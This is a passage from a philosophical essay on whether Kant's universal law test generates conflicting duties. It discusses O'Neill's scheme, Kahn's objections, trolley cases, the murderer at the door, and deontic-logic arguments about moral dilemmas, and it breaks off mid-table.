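Kahn argues that O'Neill's scheme contradicts itself. He considers four maxims of living on a vegan diet, each with a different occasional supplement: a human child, a human adult, a mealworm or a termite. Any two of these maxims are contraries because, for example, mealworms and termites cannot both be everyone's only supplement.

Kahn assumes that the two cannibal maxims fail the test and the two insect maxims pass. He doesn't defend this with a detailed interpretation of the test, but anyone who denies it has to say that the test is wrong about cannibalism or about insects, which would be worse. The scheme then gives these results:

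1. The child maxim and the adult maxim both fail, so each is merely permissible.
2. The mealworm maxim and the termite maxim both pass, so each is merely permissible.
3. The child maxim fails and the mealworm maxim passes, so the child maxim is impermissible and the mealworm maxim is obligatory.

The child maxim is now both merely permissible and impermissible, and the mealworm maxim is both merely permissible and obligatory. Parallel comparisons also produce contradictory verdicts for the adult and termite maxims. Kahn objects that the scheme gives the same maxim two incompatible verdicts, which is a separate problem from its permitting eating children.

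The problem arises because a maxim has many contraries and the scheme compares it with one at a time. Kahn gets the same result without the cannibalism example, using the maxims of becoming a doctor and not an engineer, becoming an engineer and not a doctor, and becoming a violent criminal instead of either.

The case of the borrowed weapon has the same structure. The maxim of returning things when the owner asks is contrary to the maxim of keeping them when it suits one. The first passes the universal law test and the second fails, so O'Neill's scheme makes it obligatory to act on the first. Another maxim is to keep things when handing them over would endanger people. One of its contraries is to hand over whatever the owner demands, regardless of what happens to anyone else, to save oneself trouble. That contrary plausibly fails for the same reason as Kant's maxim of indifference to people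 in need, which would make it obligatory to act on the maxim of keeping dangerous things. When his friend comes for the weapon, the borrower then has a duty to return it and a duty to keep it.

This would be the collision of duties that Kant thought inconceivable. But it comes from the rule O'Neill added for turning permissions into obligations, not from the test itself, which still produces only two permissions and two prohibitions.

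### Can anyone repair the scheme?

Kahn considers several repairs. One is to treat both a maxim and its contrary as impermissible when both fail, at least in cases like the cannibal diets. This removes the contradiction about eating children and is closer to Kant. But if it is applied to every case, it also condemns the toy train collector. Buying toy trains is permissible, and so is not selling them, but doing both would be impermissible. Kahn points out that we would have to give up the natural idea that if each of two things is permissible, doing both is too.

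Another repair is to say that when a maxim and its contrary both pass, they are permissible, which leaves open whether they are also obligatory. The mealworm maxim can then be permissible by comparison with termites and obligatory by comparison with children, without contradiction. But the termite maxim becomes obligatory in the same way, and nobody can follow both diets. Kahn then adds the principle that if one act is obligatory and cannot be done together with another, the other is impermissible. It follows that each maxim is both obligatory and impermissible.

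Kahn's principle is very close to Kant's remark at 6:224 that if following one of two opposed rules is a duty, following the other is contrary to duty. Kahn finds the principle intuitively plausible, and also derives it from the widely accepted thesis that people ought to take the necessary means to fulfilling their obligations. He grants that some philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas might reject it. Rejecting it would hardly rescue the scheme, though, because even people who believe in moral dilemmas don't think that choosing between mealworms and termites is one.

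Kahn's last repair makes a maxim obligatory only if it passes the universal law test and none of its contraries does. The mealworm maxim is no longer obligatory, because the termite maxim passes as well. The borrower has no duty to act on the maxim of returning things, because the maxim of keeping dangerous things passes. All the contradictions between duties disappear. Kahn objects that every maxim has infinitely many contraries, so no human being could ever find out that a maxim is obligatory.

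This objection seems too strong, because people can show that something holds for infinitely many cases without checking each one. If everyone adopted any contrary of "I will help some others sometimes", nobody would help anybody. If the maxim of never helping fails because it would lead to a world without help, all of these contraries fail for the same reason. The repaired rule may therefore be usable for the duty to help, though other duties may not allow such a shortcut.

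One might also try to give each maxim a single contrary by pairing only maxims of the form "to do this" and "not to do this". Kahn answers that this again gives the wrong result in the toy train case. The only contrary of "buy trains and never sell them" would be "sell trains or never buy them". This second maxim passes the universal law test, so people considering the matter would have a duty to adopt it, and the collector would be acting wrongly.

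### Does the test yield any obligations?

Kahn claims more broadly that if the universal law test were our only moral standard, we would have prohibitions but no obligations. He argues in *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations* that whenever one maxim is permissible, the person deliberating has another permissible maxim available. Someone considering volunteering at a soup kitchen might adopt the maxim of helping at local kitchens, helping when kitchens are short of staff, helping at weekends, or helping when a friend comes along. Since several of these maxims are permissible, none is obligatory.

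A common reply is that specific maxims contain the general one. On this view, anyone who resolves to help her child move house has also resolved to help some others sometimes, so she has adopted the obligatory maxim without thinking about it. Kahn denies that people act on a maxim merely because their other maxims entail it. He compares this to belief, where someone who believes one thing would be justified in believing whatever follows from it but may never have drawn the conclusion.

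Kahn may well be right that no particular wording of a maxim is obligatory, but it is less clear that no act is obligatory. In one of his examples, a person who owes money to a friend may adopt either the maxim of always paying debts or the narrower maxim of always paying debts to friends. The friend gets the money under either maxim. If every maxim of refusing to pay fails the test, then a debtor who thinks about it is not permitted to refuse, even though no single maxim of paying is obligatory.

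Kahn would answer that the debtor might fail to pay without acting on any maxim, for instance because he was asleep or had never thought about it. This is a fair objection to a theory meant to explain all our positive duties. It matters much less for conflicts of duty, because the borrower is awake and facing the owner, so whatever he decides, he will act on some maxim. Kahn also doesn't challenge the test's prohibitions, and even suggests that they might be all we need from it. If the test forbade every maxim of returning the weapon and every maxim of keeping it, the borrower would have no permissible choice, even without a positive duty in Kahn's sense.

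### Duindam's reply

Duindam agrees that we cannot derive positive duties from the opposites of forbidden maxims, but he thinks we can derive them another way. Besides asking whether we could rationally will a maxim as a universal law, he asks whether we could rationally fail to will it.

Duindam relies on the principle that whoever wills an end must either will the necessary means or give up the end. A thirsty person who wants to quench her thirst must make drinking something her aim, not merely refrain from refusing to drink. He then argues that every agent has a second-order end of achieving whatever particular ends they have now or will have later. The help of others is a necessary means to at least some of these, since nobody would survive infancy without it. So rationality requires every agent to will that everyone adopt the happiness of others as an end. He gives a similar argument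 for the duty to develop one's own abilities, since we don't know which ends we will have later.

Kahn (2024), in *On a Recent Attempt to Derive Positive Duties from Kant's Formula*, answers Duindam with a dilemma. If Duindam is testing the maxim of someone who deliberately adopts no position on helping others, he hasn't dealt with people who have never thought about it. If he is testing the mere absence of a maxim, he is no longer using Kant's test, because Kant's formula evaluates actions through their maxims. Kahn adds that the argument about developing one's abilities never uses the idea of a universal law, only reasoning about means and ends.

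The dilemma is hard to escape if one holds Duindam to the wording of Kant's formula. But even if his derivation works, it doesn't produce contradictory duties. He derives two duties to have certain ends, and a person can care about other people's happiness and her own development at the same time, however busy she is. Duindam does think that having an end can oblige someone to perform a particular act, such as saving a life when it is easy and safe. Such an obligation could conflict with a prohibition if the only way to save one person were to wrong another.

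### Double failure

Let A again be the act of returning the weapon. For a real contradiction, the test would have to produce both OA and O¬A. Given Kleingeld's rule about acts, O¬A holds if every maxim on which the borrower could return the weapon fails, and OA holds if every maxim on which he could decide not to return it fails. Both hold only if all the maxims on both sides fail, which is double failure.

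The universal law test can reject a maxim on each side without producing contradictory duties. The borrower may not keep the weapon because it suits him, and he may not return it to save himself trouble without caring who gets hurt. Both maxims fail, but he has better reasons available for either act, and a single universalisable maxim on either side prevents the contradiction.

Kahn discusses a related possibility in criticizing Herman, whose view implies that everybody has adopted one maxim of each contradictory pair. If both maxims of some pair failed the test, everybody would necessarily be doing wrong. He thinks her best reply is that no pair has two failing maxims, because it is plausible that if never doing something is impermissible, doing it sometimes is permissible. Contrary maxims are less of a problem. Never helping anyone and always helping the Nazis carry out their genocide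 are contrary maxims that both fail, but most people easily avoid both.

Kahn's suggested reply to Herman is convincing for general policies, since a person who must sometimes do something can usually wait for a suitable occasion. It is less convincing for a single decision that nobody can postpone. If there are cases of double failure, they will be emergencies in which both of a person's two options have terrible consequences.

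Proving that an emergency is a double failure is much harder than disproving it, because a single passing maxim is enough to disprove it, while a proof needs a general reason why every maxim on both sides must fail. How hard it is to find such a reason depends partly on how much detail a maxim may include about the situation.

### Two failing maxims at the switch

The most promising candidate is the trolley problem, which grew out of a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Rodríguez-González Barredo (2023), in *Can Kant tell us what to do?*, formulates a maxim for each option. One is to refrain from saving the larger number to avoid causing the death of the smaller. The other is to save the larger number even if this means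 causing the death of the smaller.

He finds no contradiction in conception in either maxim, since people could act on both as universal laws. But he argues that a rational person could not will either of them. Rational agents pursue ends, so they cannot will anything that destroys the conditions for pursuing ends, which include the lives of rational beings. The maxim of diverting the trolley fails because anyone who acts on it accepts a killing.

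His argument against the maxim of refraining starts from a different case, in which someone has to kill either one person or five and kills the five to spare the one. This is plainly wrong. He has already argued that duties not to harm have no automatic priority over duties to help. He therefore thinks that nobody can will a maxim of deliberately leaving five people to die either, because resolving not to save them gives up a duty towards them.

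The argument against refraining is the weaker of the two. Even if duties not to harm don't always take priority, it doesn't follow that declining to help always violates a duty. In a footnote, Rodríguez-González Barredo quotes Kleingeld's view that not helping is impermissible when a person has failed to adopt the maxim of helping, or acts on the principle of never helping anyone. A bystander who leaves the switch alone because she refuses to kill may have done neither. She may help people at every other opportunity, and Kant allows one maxim of duty to limit another.

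The argument against diverting is open to doubt for a different reason. If everyone in such situations saved the larger number, a person who ended up on the tracks would be five times as likely to be among those saved as to be the one killed. It is not obvious why someone who wants to stay alive and pursue her ends could not will this. Rodríguez-González Barredo reaches his verdict by reading the universal law test together with Kant's Formula of Humanity, which tells us to use humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. On his reading, one must never act against a person's rational nature, and one may not weigh it. Kant did regard his formulas as versions of a single law, but the double verdict depends on the Formula of Humanity, and a reader who applies the universal law test separately may not find two failures.

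Rodríguez-González Barredo thinks one relevant maxim, "I shall strive to save everyone", is acceptable even though the case makes success impossible, so he doesn't conclude that the bystander does wrong whatever she does. To reconcile this with the principle that ought implies can, he cites Kant's remark that it must be possible either to fulfil a duty completely or to come indefinitely closer to fulfilling it. What striving requires depends on the wider circumstances. The bystander might divert the trolley in the hope that the five will warn the person on the side track, or leave it alone and call someone who can help. He denies that saving five is closer to the ideal merely because five is more than one, and rejects David Cummiskey's argument that Kant's principles favour saving the greater number.

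If the bystander can strive to save everyone whether she diverts the trolley or leaves it alone, then each option has an acceptable maxim and this is not a double failure. But trolley cases usually rule out warnings and rescuers. A bystander who knows that the person on the side track will die can hardly claim to be striving to save him as she sends the trolley his way. Rodríguez-González Barredo himself forbids people to evade their duties with irrelevant maxims, such as contemplating the beauty of nature while lives are in danger. He would say that such an isolated case leaves out what we need to solve it. But someone who has to act in it will want to know whether any more explicit maxim is acceptable.

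### Saving more lives without using anyone

Kleingeld offers one. Her imaginary agent, Manuela, must choose quickly and knows nothing more about the six people. Her maxim is to save more lives rather than fewer, provided that she uses nobody as a means to this end without their actual consent. Manuela reasons that diverting the trolley will save five people and kill one, so she diverts it.

Kleingeld holds that whether the bystander uses the one person merely as a means depends on her reasoning, not on what causes what. An agent uses someone merely as a means if her plan uses that person as a means and she has not, as a matter of principle, made this use conditional on the person's actual consent. The one person on an ordinary side track has no such role in the bystander's plan, because his presence contributes nothing to saving the five. By contrast, anyone who pushes a heavy man off a footbridge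 to stop the trolley with his body must use him as a means, so pushing is impermissible. The footbridge case therefore presents no double failure as long as some maxim of leaving the man alone passes.

Kleingeld states Manuela's maxim for a harder case that Thomson devised, in which the side track loops back towards the five. The trolley would reach them from the other side if the one person's heavy body didn't stop it. Another agent, Tili, diverts the trolley so that the one person's body will stop it, and she uses him merely as a means. Manuela diverts it to the side where fewer people will die. She knows that his body will stop the trolley, but Kleingeld maintains that she only predicts this and does not use him as a means. If diverting the trolley is permissible at all, it is permissible for both agents, though only Manuela's maxim is acceptable.

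Rodríguez-González Barredo objects that Manuela's reasoning must take the one person into account, because she would not divert the trolley if more people were on the side track than on the main one. In his reconstruction, she reasons that she must minimise the number of deaths, that to do so she must cause the death of the smaller number, and that she must therefore cause their death. In the second step, she treats their death as the means to her end.

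This objection fails for the ordinary side track. It shows that the one person's death enters into Manuela's reasoning, which Kleingeld doesn't deny, but something can enter into a person's reasoning without being a means. A doctor choosing between two drugs compares their side effects, but the patient doesn't recover by means of them. Diverting the trolley saves the five, and it would still save them if the person on the side track jumped clear. The objection is much stronger for the looped track. If he jumped clear there, the five would die, and it is hard to believe that Manuela can know this and still leave his body out of her plan. Kahn's *Kantian Trolleyology* surveys six Kantian treatments of the problem and finds significant difficulties in all of them, including Kleingeld's.

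Kleingeld thinks Manuela's reasoning stands a good chance of meeting Kant's standards, but she doesn't settle whether diverting the trolley is permissible, because the Formula of Humanity also requires us to promote people as ends. She also doesn't apply the universal law test to the maxim. The maxim seems likely to pass, at least on Korsgaard's practical reading, because more people would survive if everyone followed it, which is what Manuela wants.

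A bystander who does nothing can also act on a maxim, that it is better to do nothing than to kill someone. Kleingeld notes that commentators generally don't accuse her of using the five as means, because their deaths play no part in her plan. If her maxim or Manuela's passes, the switch case is not a double failure, and if both pass, the bystander may do either. To show that she can't avoid acting wrongly, one would have to show that both maxims fail, along with every other maxim on which a decent person might pull the switch or leave it alone.

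## Does rewriting the maxim remove the conflict?

The borrower who holds on to his mad friend's sword is keeping another man's property and also preventing a killing. Both descriptions are true, but they suggest different maxims. "I will keep what I borrowed when it suits me" fails the universal law test, while "I will keep a weapon from someone who would hurt people with it" passes. If he may choose the description, he can apparently choose the verdict too, and so end any conflict of duties by rewording one of his maxims.

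### One act, many descriptions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this objection in 1958. She called Kant's rule about universalisable maxims useless unless someone stipulates which descriptions of an action are relevant. She thought Kant's convictions about lying were so rigid that he never considered describing a lie more specifically, as a lie told in certain circumstances.

We can truthfully describe what Harry Truman did as putting ink on paper, signing a document, or killing two hundred thousand innocent people. A maxim of signing documents would pass any test, but someone who examined only that maxim would learn nothing about the atomic bombings.

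A maxim can also be so detailed that almost any act passes the universalization test. Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, imagines a man who wants to kill a neighbour for playing the piano at night. His supposed maxim is to murder every loud pianist who lives in a certain kind of flat, trained as an accountant, and has a height and weight specified to several decimal places. Probably only one person fits this description, so if everyone followed the maxim, there would be one more murder and the killer would sleep soundly. The borrower could likewise resolve to keep any sword lent to him on a particular date by a friend with a particular name, and lending would easily survive if everyone followed that maxim.

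### Which maxim does the person have?

Onora O'Neill replies that Kant's test applies to the maxim on which a person actually acts, not to just any true description of the action. The killer in the example would still want his victim dead if the man turned out to be a centimetre shorter, or a dentist rather than a pianist. Neither detail belongs to his maxim, which is something like "I will kill people who disturb my sleep." Pruss agrees that nobody can choose a maxim at will, and points out that the victim's weight is irrelevant to the reasons for killing him.

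Korsgaard adds that a maxim must include the person's reason. The Kant scholar Paul Dietrichson had discussed a woman whose maxim is to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth. Korsgaard objects that this isn't a properly formulated maxim, because a low birth weight isn't recognisable as a reason for killing a child. The universal law test is a test of whether a reason is sufficient, so it can only be applied to a maxim that includes one.

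These replies deal with most tailored maxims, but they assume that people know what their maxims are, which Kant doubted. He thought people habitually deceive themselves about their motives and make selfish choices look moral. A borrower who has grown fond of the sword may sincerely say that he is keeping it for his neighbours' sake. Also, while the borrower is still deliberating, he hasn't acted on any maxim, so he can't simply identify which one is his. He can only ask which considerations would really move him, and several might.

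According to Barbara Herman, people notice the features a maxim has to mention because they have learned what she calls rules of moral salience. By learning these rules, they come to see, for example, that an act would be a lie or would cause someone pain. The rules supply the categories in which a person describes the situation, but they don't determine what the person should do. The person then puts the resulting maxim to Kant's test.

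This means the borrower's maxim must include two facts that a decent upbringing would have taught him to notice: the sword belongs to someone else, and people may die if he hands it over. Instead of testing "I will return what I borrow" by itself, he has to test a maxim that mentions the consideration against it, such as "I will return a weapon to its mad owner, although he may kill someone, because it is his." The opposing maxim must also mention the consideration against it, so it becomes "I will keep a weapon from its owner, although it is his, while he is mad and may kill someone."

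But Anscombe's question also applies to the rules of salience, because we need some way to decide which ones are right. A slaveholder's son might learn to notice who owned a person but not whether that person had consented to anything. His maxims would then omit consent, and universalising them wouldn't add it. Herman grounds the rules in respect for persons as ends, which gives a reason to reject the son's rules. That reason comes from the Formula of Humanity, however, so the universal law test isn't enough by itself.

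### The charge of emptiness

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought that the test could settle very little by itself. He criticised a case in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, similar to the borrower's, in which a man holds a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. Kant argues that a law allowing everyone to deny deposits that nobody can prove would destroy itself, because there would then be no deposits. Hegel asked what was contradictory about a world without deposits. Such a world conflicts only with the belief that property ought to exist, which Kant's formula cannot establish. *The Good Will as the highest moral ideal* (Ramak, 2025) summarises the more general charge that a formalistic ethics cannot tell people which particular act to perform.

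Korsgaard's practical reading gives a good answer to Hegel in Kant's example. The man denies the deposit to get richer, and he could not get richer that way if nobody entrusted anything to anyone. Making his maxim a universal law would defeat his purpose whether or not property ought to exist. But a revolutionary who keeps deposits to destroy the institution of property would get what he wants if everyone copied him. Hegel could fairly say that anyone who condemns the revolutionary has assumed the value of property without deriving it from the test.

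John Stuart Mill, who settled conflicts of duty by appeal to utility, objected instead in the first chapter of *Utilitarianism* that Kant failed "almost grotesquely" to show any contradiction in everyone adopting outrageously immoral rules. According to Mill, Kant showed only that nobody would choose the consequences.

If Mill is right, Kant was really judging rules by the results of everyone following them. One could still speak of a contradiction by defining a rational being as someone who opposes bad results. Korsgaard rejects this definition as circular, because Kant wants to prove that rational people are moral, so he can't include morality in the definition of rationality. In her own reading, she assumes only that a rational person who wills an end doesn't also will to thwart it.

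Mill's interpretation would at least offer a quick way to tell which descriptions are relevant, since a detail would matter if it changed the consequences. Kantians need another standard. The person's own reason for acting is probably the best they have, but the most famous example in the literature poses a serious problem for it.

### The murderer's question

In 1797 the writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher", Immanuel Kant, for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether a friend of ours he is pursuing is hiding in our house. English-speaking philosophers call this the case of the murderer at the door.

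Constant didn't invent the example. Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on Kant and lying, traces it to Augustine and compares it to Plato's case of the borrowed weapon. In both cases, a person has to decide whether to honour a strict obligation when honouring it is likely to cause great harm. Plato's case also involves truthfulness, since Socrates and Cephalus agree in the *Republic* that one should neither return the weapon to the mad friend nor tell him the whole truth.

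Constant proposed rewriting the principle so that telling the truth is a duty only towards someone who has a right to the truth, and he argued that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant rejected the amendment in his reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He thought a "right to the truth" made no sense, because truth is not a possession that one can grant to one person and refuse to another. He also insisted that the duty to be truthful applies no matter whom one is speaking to.

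Kant restricts his question to a person who cannot avoid answering yes or no. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, explains that the murderer forces an answer by threatening to kill the householder too. This threat rules out both silence and Augustine's suggestion that the householder should say he knows where the man is but will never reveal it.

Scholars still dispute which statements the duty covers. Allen Wood thinks it covers declarations, which are statements that other people are entitled to rely on as truthful. *Wie lautet die formale Rechtspflicht zur Wahrhaftigkeit in Über ein vermeintes Recht* (2025) argues instead that it covers necessary statements, which a speaker cannot avoid making. Kant's wording supports this second reading in several places, though he also demands truthfulness "in all declarations". The householder's forced answer is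 clearly a necessary statement. It is less clear whether it is a declaration in Wood's sense, since a killer may not be entitled to rely on an answer he has extorted.

Kant concedes that the lie doesn't wrong the murderer, but he argues that it wrongs humanity because it undermines trust in statements as far as one person can, and all rights based on contracts depend on that trust. Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate" and notes that the theologian Johann David Michaelis had published it in 1750. One lie to a killer will not stop people from trusting contracts. Kant can reply that he objects to the principle behind the lie rather than its effects, since he describes the wrong as formal rather than material. But he would then have to show that this principle also permits the lies that do damage contracts, and "I will lie to someone who is about to commit murder" permits hardly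 any of them.

Kant's treatment of the friend is more consistent with the rest of his theory. He distinguishes harming someone from wronging him, and holds that a truthful answer harms the friend only by accident. The friend has no right to demand a lie, since nobody can have a claim opposed to all law. Kant therefore sees no conflict between truthfulness and protecting the friend. The householder may protect the friend in any honest way he can find, and if there is none, he breaches no duty by failing to protect him.

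Kant holds the liar responsible even for the unlucky consequences of a lie. If the friend has slipped out unnoticed, and the lie sends the murderer back into the street, where he finds and kills the friend, the liar is in Kant's view answerable for the death.

Many of Kant's admirers would like to disown the essay. H. J. Paton blamed it on Kant's bad temper in old age, and Wood treats Kant's absolute statements about lying as rhetorical exaggerations meant to improve his readers. Timmermann objects that Kant would then be lying about lying in order to prevent lies. The essay is also not an isolated lapse, since in the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant classes truthfulness as a duty to oneself and condemns any untruthful declaration as self-degradation, and nothing about the listener could change that.

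### Lying to a deceiver

Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that the universal law test permits the lie if one describes the circumstances properly. A murderer who expects to learn something by asking must suppose that the householder doesn't know what he is planning. Even if everybody lies to murderers and he knows this, he will believe the answer, because he thinks the householder takes him for an ordinary visitor. The lie still works when everyone tells it, so there is no practical contradiction. The murderer's own deception has created a situation that, in Korsgaard's words, "universalization cannot reach".

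The argument fails if the murderer announces that he has come to kill the friend, because he will then expect anyone in the householder's position to lie and won't believe a denial. Korsgaard accepts this limit. She recommends refusing to answer, and permits a lie if the murderer extorts an answer by force, but only because the lie is then a form of self-defence, which is a separate justification.

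Korsgaard's main argument assumes that the murderer hides his purpose, but in the older versions of the story he makes no secret of it and arrives with his sword drawn. Timmermann asks why anyone should be free to lie to a devious murderer but not to an honest one. This is hard to answer because the friend is in equal danger from both. The murderer's deception explains why the lie would work even if everyone told such lies, but it doesn't seem to make the lie right.

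Korsgaard raises a further difficulty herself. A philanthropist goes from house to house pretending to conduct a survey, in order to find people who meet his criteria for a gift. Someone who knows his secret could get money by giving false answers. The philanthropist is a deceiver too, so this lie is as universalisable as the lie to the murderer. Korsgaard agrees that she can't show that it is impermissible, but she finds no good reason to tell it. She thinks the person should instead tell the philanthropist that they know what he is doing.

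Pruss denies that even the lie to the devious murderer passes. He argues that if the maxim were a universal law, the murderer could reason that everyone who is talking to a murderer lies, that this person is talking to a murderer, and that this person will therefore lie. Korsgaard can block the inference only if the maxim is "lie when you *believe* you are talking to a murderer", because the murderer thinks the householder doesn't believe this. Pruss argues that the maxim is simply "lie to murderers."

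He supports this by appealing to what people value. Someone whose maxim is to learn from the wise wants to learn from people who are wise, not just people she thinks are wise. If she has mistaken a fool for a wise person, a friend can help by telling her. He also describes a drug that cures one disease but kills patients with another that doctors easily mistake for it. A doctor who knows that a patient has the curable disease is right to prescribe the drug. But if every doctor gave it to every patient they thought they knew had that disease, the deaths would outweigh the cures. Testing the version of the maxim about beliefs would therefore wrongly condemn the correct prescription.

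Pruss is persuasive about how people state their reasons, but his version of the test imagines a very odd world. People there lie to all murderers, including those they have no idea are murderers. Pruss accepts this because Kant speaks of a law of nature, which would operate whatever people knew. Yet the murderer can see through the householder's lie only because the law makes householders respond to facts they don't know. It is doubtful that a test for human choices should assume this. Either way, Anscombe's problem has reappeared in one of the most careful discussions of the example, since the verdict depends on whether the maxim contains the word "believe".

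*Lying, Deception and Kant* makes the same point about deception without words. If fugitives always planted false clues about where they were hiding, such as a hat, murderers would shoot everywhere except under the hat. Korsgaard's solution doesn't help a fugitive whose pursuer chases him openly, because that pursuer isn't deceiving anyone.

### When the two formulas disagree

Korsgaard thinks every lie is wrong under the Formula of Humanity. An act treats someone merely as a means if that person cannot possibly assent to it, and nobody can assent to a deception, because a lie works only on a person who doesn't know what is going on. Someone who sees through a false promise to repay money may hand the money over anyway, but she is then giving a present rather than accepting a promise.

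Korsgaard argues that the universal law test permits the lie to the devious murderer and the Formula of Humanity forbids it. Kant thought the two formulas stated the same law. If both claims are true, that law both permits and forbids the same lie.

Korsgaard avoids the contradiction by giving the formulas different roles. She borrows the structure from John Rawls, who separated principles for a just society from principles for dealing with injustice. The Formula of Humanity is an ideal to live up to in ordinary life. When living up to it would make a person a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards. The universal law test is a minimum that nobody may violate, however bad the circumstances. A person who rightly lies to the murderer can still regret having to fall short of the ideal.

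Korsgaard thinks the lie is more than permissible on this theory. A person of good character will tell it, partly from the duty to help others and partly from self-respect, since the murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty as a tool. Michael Cholbi argued in 2009 for a stronger Kantian conclusion, that lying to save an innocent person can be required. He began from the perfect duty to preserve one's own life, which he thought could require lying to an unjust attacker, and extended the argument to the lives of others. His argument has the advantage that it does not depend on whether the murderer is devious. But it makes two perfect duties conflict, so anyone who accepts it has to explain why the duty to be truthful gives way.

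Korsgaard's two levels describe the householder's position well, but they work only if the lie passes the universal law test. If Pruss is right that it fails, even the minimum standard forbids the lie. And if the murderer is honest, Korsgaard has to rely on self-defence, which she explains through the Formula of Humanity, even though she says that formula doesn't apply when one is dealing with evil.

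### "Return what you borrow unless ..."

An alternative is to write the exceptions into the maxim from the start. The borrower's rule becomes "Return what you borrow unless the owner has gone mad and would hurt someone with it." This rule doesn't require him to return the sword in that case, so it can't conflict with his duty to protect people.

Kant rejected exceptions to a principle, but he accepted Constant's idea that a true principle sometimes needs a "middle principle" to show how it applies. Constant's example was the principle that nobody is bound by laws he had no part in making, which applies in a large country because people take part through representatives. Kant approved of the example. He wrote that middle principles can define more closely how a principle applies to actual cases but can never contain exceptions to it, since exceptions would destroy its universality. Representation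 gives citizens a way to take part in making laws, whereas Constant's clause about a right to the truth releases people from a duty that Kant thought they still had.

The distinction is hard to apply, partly because Kant used the word "exception" inconsistently. The *Groundwork* describes a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in favour of inclination, which suggests that imperfect duties do allow some. But Kant held that all duties are valid without exception. Zimmermann (2023), in *Was versteht Kant unter einer „Ausnahme“?*, argues that Kant used the term in different senses. Keeping someone's sword because it is handsome would certainly be an exception in favour of inclination. The owner's madness might instead help define what the duty to return things requires.

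One can check this by universalising the amended maxim. If everyone refused to return weapons to owners who had become dangerously mad, people would still lend them. Few lenders expect to go mad, and a sane lender has good reason to want his friends to keep his sword from him if he does. The maxim therefore passes. A duty to return the sword now would require every maxim of keeping it to fail, and this one doesn't. Rewriting the maxim therefore removes the conflict in this case, because the borrower can see that he has no such duty without first deciding whether safety matters more than property.

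Rewriting the maxim works much less well for the householder. His amended maxim might be "I will not lie unless a life depends on it." If everyone followed this, a murderer who had announced his purpose would not believe the answer and would search the house. The exception therefore fails on the practical reading, which permits the lie to a devious murderer. Most people would keep the exception anyway because they think the friend's life matters more or that the murderer has forfeited any claim to honesty, and the new wording only records that opinion.

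Samuel Johnson, whom Timmermann quotes, thought one might lie to a murderer about which way a man had gone, because one already had an obligation not to betray the man. He reached this exception by openly deciding which obligation took precedence. There is nothing wrong with that, but the decision settles the conflict, and amending the rule only records the result.

The broadest exception is the least informative. "Return what you borrow unless a stronger duty forbids it" can't conflict with any other duty, but it doesn't help a borrower work out which duty is stronger. Someone may instead add particular exceptions, first for a mad owner, then for a stolen sword, then for a sword that carries the plague. If he adds each exception only after deciding what to do in that case, he can't use the rule to decide the next one.

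The borrower could instead have added an exception to the other rule: "Protect people from harm unless you would have to keep what isn't yours." This avoids the conflict just as well, but he would then have to return the sword. Anyone who adds an exception to only one of the rules needs a reason for choosing that one. The borrower has such a reason, because lending exists for the benefit of people who can use their things safely, and lenders themselves would want the exception.

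Sometimes there is no such reason on either side. Suppose an innkeeper has carelessly promised his last bed to two travellers. If his maxim were "Keep your promises unless you have promised the same thing to someone else", he would be released from both promises and could let the bed to a third traveller. If the exception were "unless you promised it to someone else first", the bed would go to the traveller he promised first. That is a sensible rule for an inn, but he could just as consistently favour whoever is ill or has walked further. He would have to decide what matters most before he knew which exception to write.

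## Are conflicting duties a logical contradiction?

The innkeeper could stop looking for an exception and admit that he owes his last bed to each of the two travellers. Suppose he is not to blame, because he had two beds when he made his promises and the roof has since fallen in on one of the beds. Kant would deny that he can have both duties. Many philosophers have gone further and suspected that anyone who asserts both duties contradicts himself, like someone who says the bed is both empty and occupied.

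Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can be used to check this. Let A now stand for giving the bed to the first traveller and B for giving it to the second, with O again meaning "ought". The innkeeper's predicament then consists of three statements: OA, OB, and that he cannot do both A and B. None of these is the negation of another. Even OA and O¬A do not contradict each other without an extra premise about duty. Belief works the same way. A confused guest may believe both that the inn is full and that it isn't, and a novelist can say so without contradicting himself. The novelist would contradict himself only by writing that she believes the inn is full and that she doesn't believe it is.

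### Rules that someone could always obey

The innkeeper's rules are consistent by Ruth Barcan Marcus's standard, which requires only that there be some possible world where people can always obey all the rules. "Keep every promise" meets this standard because there could be a world where roofs never fall in and nobody promises more than he can deliver. According to the PhilArchive abstract of her 1980 paper, Marcus thought that moral dilemmas are real but don't make a moral code inconsistent.

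Some pairs of rules do fail her test. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport, as such, and also thinks he ought to go foxhunting, as such. No change in the world would let him obey both. Williams doubted that such people raise any interesting questions, and considered only conflicts that arise from the facts.

Marcus's standard is easy to meet, and a code that meets it may still be very hard to live by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could obey both rules if no client ever lied, but she can't when her client does. The encyclopedia suggests that philosophers who dislike dilemmas worry less about consistency than about guidance, because a theory with dilemmas recommends two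 acts that nobody can do together. A theory can also fail to guide by recommending nothing, which the Kantian philosopher Thomas Hill calls a gap.

This is a reasonable complaint about a theory, but not a charge of contradiction. The innkeeper's predicament leads to a contradiction only with further principles about duty.

### The argument from inheritance

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, McConnell (1978) set out two arguments of this kind. He had noticed that philosophers often called dilemmas incoherent but rarely explained what the incoherence was.

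One of his arguments uses a principle called deontic consistency, that nobody has a duty to do what he has a duty not to do. In symbols, this is OA → ¬O¬A, where the arrow means "if ... then". The argument also uses a principle we can call inheritance, that whoever ought to do something ought to do whatever necessarily goes with it. In symbols, this is □(B → C) → (OB → OC), where □ means "necessarily, given how the world is".

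| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | The promise to the first traveller |
| 2 | OB | The promise to the second traveller |
| 3 | He cannot do both A and B | The fallen roof |
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | From 3: if he does B, he doesn't do A |
| 5 | OB → O¬A | From 4, by inheritance |
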